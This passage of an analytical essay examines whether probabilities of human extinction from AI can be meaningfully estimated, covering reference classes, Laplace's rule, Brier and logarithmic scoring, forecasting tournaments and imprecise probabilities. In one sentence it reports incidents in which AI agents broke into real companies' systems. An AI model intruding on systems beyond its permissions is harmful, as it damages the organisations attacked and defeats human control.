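If the annual risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that, and probably lower than 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% per century. Using the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo*, they get a probable upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century, the same as for a typical mammal.

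The agreement is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but we can infer almost nothing about AI from it, because these upper limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that the limits are not guaranteed to hold for dangers our ancestors never faced.

The extinction rate for species depends heavily on the period chosen. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02%. But about 543 of the 29,400 vertebrate species in the analysis have disappeared since 1900, largely because of humans. That is roughly 1.5% per century, about 75 times the background rate. Someone who fears that AI will affect people as people have affected other animals may think the last century is the better guide. But this assumes that AI will compete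 with people for what they need to live, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Past technologies are another candidate, and none of them has caused human extinction. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to conclude from a clean record. Suppose each technology has the same unknown chance *p* of causing extinction, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the outset. After *n* technologies without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is

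$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If the forecaster counts 50 past technologies, the estimated probability of extinction is 1 in 52, or about 2%. With 1,000, it is about 0.1%. The historical record doesn't settle which count to use, because there is no fixed way to divide it into technologies. The steam engine and the steam locomotive, for example, could count as one technology or two.

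Laplace's rule also starts from a strange assumption. Before anyone had invented anything, it would have given the first technology a 50% chance of killing everyone, and humanity only a 1 in 51 chance of surviving the first 50. Those odds are implausible for inventions like pottery. A more sensible starting assumption would give technology in general a much lower chance of causing extinction, though it might not for AI. The track record is also subject to survivorship bias, since if an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it.

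| Reference class | Calculation | Chance of extinction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mammal species | 1 in 10,000 centuries | 0.01% per century | Every danger that people have created |
| Vertebrate species since 1900 | 543 of 29,400 in about 120 years | 1.5% per century | People's ability to see a threat and respond |
| 1,000 past technologies | 1/1,002 | 0.1% for the next one | Anything special about AI |
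| 50 past technologies | 1/52 | 2% for the next one | Anything special about AI |
| Machines more intelligent than people (none so far) | 1/2 | 50% for the first one | Nearly everything people know |

The table mixes chances per century with chances per technology, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the choice of class changes the answer by a factor of about 5,000, or about 200 without the empty class in the last row. For car insurance, it changed the answer by about 20%. I think the fairest statement of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that there are several reference classes, and the answer depends almost entirely on which one the forecaster prefers.

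### Forecasting events that happen only once

Narayanan and Kapoor write that extinction from AI has no reference class, but they add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". This concession matters because people often forecast events with poor reference classes, and sometimes do it well.

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a series of forecasting tournaments run by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for over 500 events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. It also reports that rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10 percentage points made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained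 information.

Mellers and colleagues discuss a Greek exit from the euro as an example of a unique event without a reference class. Yet Tetlock, one of the coauthors, found three reference classes for it. Whether an event has a reference class evidently depends partly on how hard someone looks for one. Greece stayed in the euro. According to a London School of Economics blog (LSE 2019), 61% of Greek voters rejected a deal in a referendum, but a week later parliament ignored the result and voted for a third bailout.

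In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations, and found that more accurate forecasters used them more often. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expect the second forecaster to be more accurate in the long run, though they accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison.

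This evidence supports both sides. It shows that people can forecast events that look unique, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny. But it also suggests that forecasters succeed partly by finding comparisons that work, and the comparisons for AI are bad. The questions were also much easier in other ways. They closed within weeks or, at most, about a year, and only 15 of the 399 in the 2019 tournament were about technology, including one about a deal between two Italian telecoms companies.

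Tetlock once described a limit to forecasting that seems to exclude AI. In *Superforecasting*, a 2016 article for business readers, he and Schoemaker wrote that companies gain little by training people to predict when the next game-changing technology will appear. They listed this, along with predicting the pattern of clouds on a given day, among problems that are "just too hard to crack". Tetlock later helped organize the XPT, so he presumably thinks asking about extinction is still worthwhile.

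### Reasoning about causes

People can also change a probability estimate by learning how something works, without similar cases to draw on. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. He had no earlier nuclear standoffs of that kind to count, so he presumably relied on what he knew about the missiles, his own generals and the Soviet leadership.

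Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the calculation a step further. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would imply a risk that year of

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{1000} \approx 0.03\%$$

That is over four times their most cautious upper bound for all natural risks combined. The one in a thousand is an assumption, and somebody could reasonably choose a much lower figure. But a reader can see exactly what would have to be true for nuclear war to have been the greater danger, without a reference class of human extinctions.

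New evidence about AI can have a similar effect. Take the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Suppose someone thinks that these were twice as likely to happen if people are eventually going to lose control of AI as they were if people aren't. Bayes' rule then says to double the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = 2 \times \text{old odds}$$

Causal evidence that doubles the odds of extinction should move a person who started at 10% to about 18%, and a person who started at 0.1% to about 0.2%. Their estimates are still about 90 times apart, because the evidence only adjusts a starting estimate, which the reference class was supposed to provide. Strong enough evidence would bring the two estimates together, as vote counts do on election night, but the evidence about extinction from AI has so far been much weaker than that.

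Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several steps can be badly wrong. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. His mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one stage is usually in a stronger position for the next. Calculations of p(doom) can go wrong in the same way. For example, if companies race to build superintelligence, they may both reach it sooner and take less care over controlling it. Errors also multiply. If a forecaster's estimate is too high by a factor of two at each of five steps, the final answer is too high by a factor of 32.

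### Alexander's defense of the numbers

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2024), defends giving probabilities to unique events, including extinction from AI. He argues in part that percentages distinguish between unlikely events better than words do. Everyone agrees that an expert can say people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely. Without percentages, the expert would need more and more adverbs to distinguish between these.

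He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much a person knows. Someone would give a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, and also to a coin they suspect is biased if they have no idea which way, even though they know more about the fair coin. A listener who wants to know about the evidence can ask. This seems right, but listeners often don't ask, and people who see the number in a newspaper headline can't.

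Alexander accepts that people are less confident in their probabilities about AI than in those about Mars or politics. If they knew nothing, he says, they should say 50%. Most people reject that figure, which he takes as a sign that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts, so a forecaster can't simply count how many past technologies have done so. The forecaster has to weigh the considerations, and Alexander thinks the result is worth stating as a number. He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

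The 50% is the weakest part of this. Laplace's rule gives the same answer when there are no past cases, and the figure depends on counting two possible outcomes, extinction and survival. Someone who listed three (extinction, survival under the rule of machines, and survival in freedom) and knew nothing about any of them would put extinction at 33%, which is Hájek's problem again. But Alexander doesn't need the 50%, because he thinks nobody is completely ignorant about the outcomes.

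Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander, though they are sometimes cited as his opponents. They object to using such numbers in policy, for instance to justify a ban on releasing AI models openly. Alexander's essay doesn't really answer that objection, because he shows that "20%" is a clear way to say what he believes, and a clearly stated belief can still be a poor basis for a law.

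Cosmos Institute makes the broader claim that an estimate with no reference class can't be wrong about the world, and therefore tells people nothing about it. I don't think this follows. If AI kills everyone in 2040, a person who said 0.01% will have been much further from the truth than one who said 30%. A single outcome could never refute the 30% estimate, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. We can check rain forecasters over many days, and we can't do this for extinction forecasters. That is a good reason to trust extinction forecasters less, but it doesn't make their estimates meaningless.

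The argument is therefore much stronger against precise probabilities than against credences in general. A forecaster who says "12%" rather than "somewhere between 1% and 30%" claims more precision than any reference class in the table can support. Many people who would refuse to give a single figure could give a range like this, which is called an imprecise probability. But the endpoints also need a justification, and a skeptic can ask why the range stops at 1% or at 30%.

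### The same objection to near-zero estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at high estimates, but it applies equally to low ones. LeCun's "below 0.01%" needs support from past cases, a theory or good judgment as much as Hubinger's "more than 10%" does. By Laplace's rule, a forecaster would need 9,998 comparable technologies, none of which caused extinction, to get down to 0.01%. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid doesn't support his estimate, because the asteroid figure comes from observed impacts and well-understood physics, and he has nothing like that for AI.

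Defenders of a very low number can reply that ignorance doesn't justify a high one. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. titotal also can't give an exact probability that Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel, but is extremely confident that he won't.

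Both examples are convincing because there is so much relevant experience. Geologists have studied Yellowstone's past eruptions, and very few of the billions of people who have lived have died from slipping on a banana peel. Nobody has comparable experience of machines more intelligent than people. LeCun can still give causal reasons for a low number, such as his claim that AI will improve gradually, but his estimate then depends almost entirely on those reasons.

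Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on high estimates because people cite those when they call for restrictions. If someone called for restrictions based on a low estimate, they say, it would deserve the same scrutiny. This is a reasonable rule about who should explain their estimates to the public, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate. They suspect that the superforecasters' 0.38% is far too high, but by their own argument they have no more basis for this than someone who suspects it is far too low.

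An estimate of exactly zero is the hardest to defend. Cosmos Institute attributes one to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and calls it a logical impossibility, arguing that nobody can rule out something whose conditions have never been tested. A 0% estimate isn't self-contradictory, but under Bayes' rule no evidence could ever change it, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero.

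## Could anyone tell a good extinction forecaster from a bad one?

Forecasters who can't explain their reasoning can still earn trust by being right often enough. If someone had a long record of accurate forecasts about extinction risks, the lack of a good reference class would matter much less, because governments could listen to that person. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have such a record, which is their second main reason for declining to give a number.

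Atanasov (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to other people, over enough questions to reduce the role of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over to extinction. They argue that if an excellent election forecaster predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing. They say testing forecasters on extinction risks doesn't work either, because the events are too rare and the forecasts take too long to check.

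### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain:

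| Outcome | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |
| It stays dry | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 |

Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 20% and says so expects a Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 30% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.17.

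The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most near zero. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0% gets a Brier penalty of 1, slightly worse than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic penalty for the 0% forecast is infinite, which no later forecasts can offset.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this asymmetry encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range, which would inflate estimates of extinction risk. In a footnote to their essay, they state more accurately that the rules reward reporting the mean of the range. If a forecaster thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the median is about 0.3% and the mean about 1.4%. The mean is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so reporting it isn't really inflation, even though it is much higher than the median.

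### The thought experiment

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them, which is a very generous assumption. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster. But for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

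The numbers are so large because F's average advantage is tiny compared with the luck involved. Call the true probability *p* and G's floor *e*, which is 0.01 here. When *p* is above *e*, both forecasters report the truth and neither has an advantage. When *p* is below *e*, G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (*e* − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

$$\int_0^e (e-p)^2\,dp = \frac{e^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

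Under the logarithmic score, the advantage on a question with *p* below *e* is approximately *p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*, so the average is

$$\int_0^e \left[p\ln\frac{p}{e} + e - p\right]dp = \frac{e^2}{4} = 0.000025$$

Luck matters far more than this on any single question. An 80% forecast, for example, gets a Brier penalty of either 0.04 or 0.64, however good the forecaster is. If the variance of the score on one question is *σ*², the variance of the average over *N* questions is *σ*²/*N*. F and G answer different questions, so their luck is independent and their variances add up. F will be ahead 95% of the time if the advantage is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

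$$N = \frac{1.645^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{(\text{average advantage})^2}$$

Under the logarithmic score, the advantage is proportional to *e*², so *N* is proportional to 1/*e*⁴. Under the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to *e*³, so *N* is proportional to 1/*e*⁶. With a floor of one in a hundred, 1/*e*⁴ is a hundred million and 1/*e*⁶ is a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants and use a variance of about 0.1 for both scores. The exact variances are about 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. Using these variances and including the constants gives roughly 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score, so Narayanan and Kapoor understated the difficulty on their own assumptions.

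### What if both forecasters answer the same questions?

Forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, which changes the result enormously. The following calculation is this report's, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. If forecasters F and G both say 80% and the event doesn't happen, they get the same penalty, so the bad luck doesn't affect the comparison. Only questions about events with true probabilities below 1% can distinguish them.

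F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is still *e*²/4. The remaining luck comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when an event with a probability below 1% does happen. G then does better than F by ln(*e*/*p*), because G gave it a higher probability. The variance of the difference between their scores is therefore about

$$\int_0^e p\left(\ln\frac{p}{e}\right)^2 dp = \frac{e^2}{4}$$

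The number of questions needed is

$$N = \frac{1.645^2 \times e^2/4}{(e^2/4)^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{e^2} \approx 108{,}000$$

The same steps for the Brier score give a variance of *e*⁴/3 and about 8.1/*e*² questions.

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 2 billion | About 108,000 |
| Brier | About 2 trillion | About 81,000 |

The figures in the last column are rough because they assume that the difference in total scores follows a normal distribution. Of the 108,000 questions, only about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. Totals that depend on so few events aren't normally distributed. If we model the number of these events with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, F's chance of winning falls from 95% to about 93%. Getting back to 95% takes about 140,000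 questions, including 1,400 on rare events.

The calculation also assumes that F and G agree exactly about everything above 1%. Real forecasters disagree there too, which can easily hide a difference in how they treat rare events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. The gap was so small relative to the variation between questions that it was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935).

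One remedy is to ask only about rare events, which would cut the test to about 1,400 questions. Organizers would have to choose the questions before they knew the answers. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only on the disasters that occurred encourages forecasters to exaggerate the risk. In the extreme case, a forecaster's best strategy would be to always predict disaster with certainty.

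A large error is even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also compares forecaster A, who puts extinction from AI at 1%, with forecaster B, who puts it at one in a million. Suppose A and B disagreed in the same way about 300 independent, observable events. If A were right, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none of them happened, so seeing none happen would be fairly strong evidence for B. The essay's claim that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for rare events in general.

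Their doubts about scoring rules have some theoretical support. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about extremes. But the proof applies to forecasts of a whole range of values, not to forecasts of yes-or-no events. The paper also develops other tools for checking forecasts of extremes.

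A test with 140,000 questions may be practical. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers analyzed about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. At ten minutes per question, one person would need over 11 years of full-time work to answer 140,000 questions, but an AI forecaster could answer them all.

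### From rare events to extinction

None of this tests forecasts of extinction itself. Nobody can collect 300 independent cases in which AI might have killed everyone, and if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. As long as people survive, the forecaster who said 0% will have the best score on that question, whatever the risk really was.

Sempere (2023) describes a milder version of the problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 50 years, and until it happens, forecasters who say roughly 0% will look better than those who correctly say 2%. The chance of going 50 years without one is about 36%. The forecasters who said 2% eventually get some credit if the catastrophe is survivable, such as a pandemic, but never if it is extinction.

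A test of extinction forecasters would have to use other rare events and assume that the skill transfers to extinction. Someone might be very good at telling a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance in elections but not know how to do it for superintelligence. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

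### What the 2025 accuracy check found

The XPT was designed partly to look for such a link, so its participants answered short-range questions as well as ones about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

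Members of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The 38 questions therefore gave participants few chances to show that they could foresee a sudden change, which is much of what an extinction forecast requires.

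On AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four measures, while experts gave it 24.6%. One of the four was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this 2.3% and experts 8.6%, so their logarithmic penalties would be about 3.8 and 2.5.

If the four results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They clearly weren't, since faster AI progress than expected explains all of them. The results still suggest that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but that doesn't show they are right about whether AI will cause human extinction.

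More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did.

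In the institute's analysis, people who forecast near-term questions more accurately did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because thirty-eight questions measure each person's skill poorly, which would make a real correlation look smaller than it is. Still, the result doesn't support using either group's forecasting record as a reason to prefer its estimates, whether the superforecasters' low ones or the experts' higher ones. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

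The same gap affects the AI-generated forecasts of the Automated AI Risk Outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) supports them partly by noting that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. At launch, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the benchmark can't show which is closest.

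### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. If people expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two colleagues, 2022) recommends the method for extinction questions because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The XPT used it for long-range questions.

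Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for good Brier scores, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly but significantly better.

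The experiment is less relevant to extinction than it looks, because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for the best Brier scores, which gave the people trying to match them a target tied to real outcomes. With extinction, neither group would have such a target. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the experiment's setup was closer to a method that replaces the outcome with a stand-in for the true answer than to reciprocal scoring proper. A second study applied reciprocal scoring to the effects of COVID-19 policies, but it could only demonstrate how the method works, because nobody can observe what would have happened without each policy.

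Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters might agree on a bad answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three match. They could all say 500 million after careful research, 100 million after a quick search, or zero without doing any work. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues propose making sure everyone knows that at least one participant, say Anna, always does the research, so that Bob and Charlie must do it too in order to match her.

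The solution works only if research leads people to the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does for AI, where there is little evidence to find. They also point out that the XPT's published medians now give everyone an easy number to agree on. A simplified version of Karger and colleagues' own model shows what this could do. A forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports

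$$f = \frac{a\,t + b\,m}{a+b}$$

where *t* is the forecaster's own estimate, *m* is what they expect others to say, and *a* and *b* are the weights on truth and on the prize. In the original model, people have only their own unbiased evidence, so they expect others to agree with them. *m* then equals *t*, and everyone reports honestly.

Suppose a forecaster privately believes 5% but expects the other group to stay at the superforecasters' old median of 0.38%. If the forecaster cares equally about the truth and the prize, they report about 2.7%. If they care nine times as much about the prize, they report about 0.8%. Other people may privately believe 5% too, but nobody could tell from the reports, and the next tournament would start from another low median. An expected median of 20% would pull the reports up in the same way.

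Forecasters who cared about the truth and knew one another's real beliefs could move away from the anchor, but those who cared only about the prize would have no reason to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds a similar problem in a simpler scheme that pays two people for giving matching reports, such as "high" or "low" for the quality of an essay. Under fairly general conditions, people drift towards giving the same report whatever they have seen, and then tend to keep giving it.

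*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) partly solves this problem with a payment rule that gives forecasters nothing if they all repeat the same uninformative prediction. They earn more if they all report honestly, but they may still keep repeating the prediction, because nobody gains by being the only one to stop.

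## Does declining to give a number imply that the risk is low?

Many people suspect that a researcher who won't give a probability of extinction has a low one in mind. They reason that everybody has to decide what to worry about, and that this depends on how likely each danger seems, so someone who sees no need to restrict AI must think extinction unlikely. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, applies part of this reasoning to the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor. She says that everyone has implicit models of what is worth worrying about, and that the two researchers clearly have theirs.

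The suspicion may be right about some people. But it depends on each person having a single probability and on outsiders being able to infer it from what the person does or recommends, and both assumptions are often false.

### The betting argument

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic argument that people have probabilities whether or not they state them. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he proposed measuring a belief by the bets a person would accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the same idea. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Arsenal wins this season's Champions League. A fan who would buy it at any price below 20 cents and sell it at any price above that has a probability of 20%, even if they have never thought of a number.

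The prices also have to be consistent with each other. A fan who pays 20 cents for that ticket and 90 cents for one that pays $1 if Arsenal *doesn't* win has spent $1.10 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1. De Finetti showed that people can avoid guaranteed losses of this kind only if their prices obey the laws of probability. Ramsey argued that nobody can avoid betting, because even going to the station is a bet that the train will run.

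A bet that pays out on human extinction is worthless because nobody would be left to collect, so the pessimist has to take money now and repay it later if people survive. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, he should have accepted only if he thought the chance of doom was at least 50%. But repaying $200 after 13 years is also equivalent to borrowing $100 at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have borrowed at that rate could have taken Caplan's money without believing in any risk, so we can't infer a person's probability from a bet without knowing their other reasons for accepting it.

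### A gap between buying and selling

People often have two prices for a ticket, the highest at which they would buy it and the lowest at which they would sell it, though Ramsey and de Finetti assumed that these were the same. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory on the two prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if people lose control of AI by 2050 but are still able to collect the money. A researcher might buy it for up to $1, sell it for $30 or more, and do neither at any price in between. Her probability is then a range from 1% to 30%. Nobody can trap her into a guaranteed loss with this ticket, because she trades only at prices that look good to her across the whole range. If she declines to buy the ticket for $10, that doesn't show she thinks the risk is below 10%, because she would also decline to sell it for $10.

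An absolute refusal to give a number would amount to a range from 0% to 100%. This is also consistent, but it makes learning from evidence impossible. If evidence doubles the odds for every probability in that range, the result is still the whole range. Hardly anyone takes that position on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, since they say that better evidence could in theory change their minds.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem for probability ranges in 2010. Suppose someone's range for an event is 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so she may turn both down, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. Anyone with a single probability would take at least one, because the first is worth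 taking below 60% and the second above 40%. Her best reply is that she should judge the two bets together. Governments should likewise judge precautions together, because they could reject several one at a time that would clearly be worthwhile as a package.

The economist John Maynard Keynes went further than Walley and held that some probabilities have no numerical value. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He accepted that people still have to act, and said they then behave as if they had done a calculation. On his view, an outsider who infers a probability from someone's behavior may be attributing to that person a number they never had.

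Frank Knight, an American economist, made a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the forecaster Jhrosenberg and a colleague accept that nuclear war is close to a textbook case of Knight's uncertainty, because there are no "statistics of past experience". But they argue that forecasters can break such a question into smaller pieces, which moves it closer to measurable risk. This probably helps with nuclear war, because some of the pieces have a history, but it helps less with AI, where one of the pieces is how machines more intelligent than people would behave.

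### What does opposing a policy imply?

People don't usually bet on extinction, but they do oppose policies. Suppose a policy costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of the risk of extinction. If *p* is the probability of extinction without the policy and *L* is the loss if it happens, the expected benefit is *prL*. Someone who compares costs with benefits and rejects the policy must think that the benefit is smaller than the cost:

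$$prL < C \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{C}{rL}$$

For illustration, let the policy cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk, and count the loss as 8 billion lives at $1 million each:

$$p < \frac{10^{12}}{0.1 \times 8 \times 10^{15}} = 0.125\%$$

So anyone who opposes the policy seems committed to believing that the probability is below one in 800. These values are only illustrative, and the limit depends heavily on them. US government agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, and using that value would lower the limit to about one in 10,000.

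The limit moves much further if the person doubts that the policy would work. It could also create new dangers. If it adds *h* to the probability of extinction while removing a share *r* of the existing risk, the limit becomes

$$p < \frac{C/L + h}{r}$$

If *h* is one percentage point, someone could put extinction at 10% and still consistently oppose the policy.

A cheaper alternative can also raise the limit. Suppose a different policy would remove 8% of the risk for $200 billion. The expensive policy then costs an extra $800 billion to remove an extra 2% of the risk, which raises the limit to 0.5%.

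| What the opponent believes | Highest probability consistent with opposing the policy |
|---|---|
| It removes 10% of the risk | 0.125% |
| A cheaper policy removes 8% for $200 billion | 0.5% |
| It removes only 1% of the risk | 1.25% |
| It removes 10% but adds one percentage point of new risk | 10.1% |
| It has no effect, or raises the risk overall | No limit |

Someone's view of the risk is even harder to infer if she has a range of probabilities. If her range is 0.01% to 10%, the policy in the first row is well worth the money at 10% but a waste of money at 0.01%. If she supports only policies that are worth the money across her whole range, her opposition shows that the bottom of the range is below 0.125%, but doesn't show how high the top is.

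The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a person may give a low probability and still support the policy. A commenter under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrated this with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect a large asteroid, the chance of it causing extinction would be about 0%, but they would still need to prepare. The *p* in the formula has to be the probability *without* the policy. The commenter thought it was unclear what "without the policy" would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product.

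### What have Narayanan and Kapoor revealed?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to raise the risk, which puts them in the last row of the table. Someone could share that view and still think extinction is 30% likely, so readers can't infer from their opposition to restrictions how high their own estimate would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor reveal more about their view of the risk when they give several reasons why published estimates may be too high. They say that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among AI safety researchers, a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment. And people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the possibility of underestimation only in a footnote, where they say they find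 the reasons for it less persuasive.

These remarks suggest that they think estimates of the risk are too high, but not by how much. The AI experts in the XPT gave a median estimate of 3%, and someone who thinks that is too high could believe 2% or 0.0001%. Their remark that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist is even less informative, because it is about who counts as a techno-optimist rather than their own estimate.

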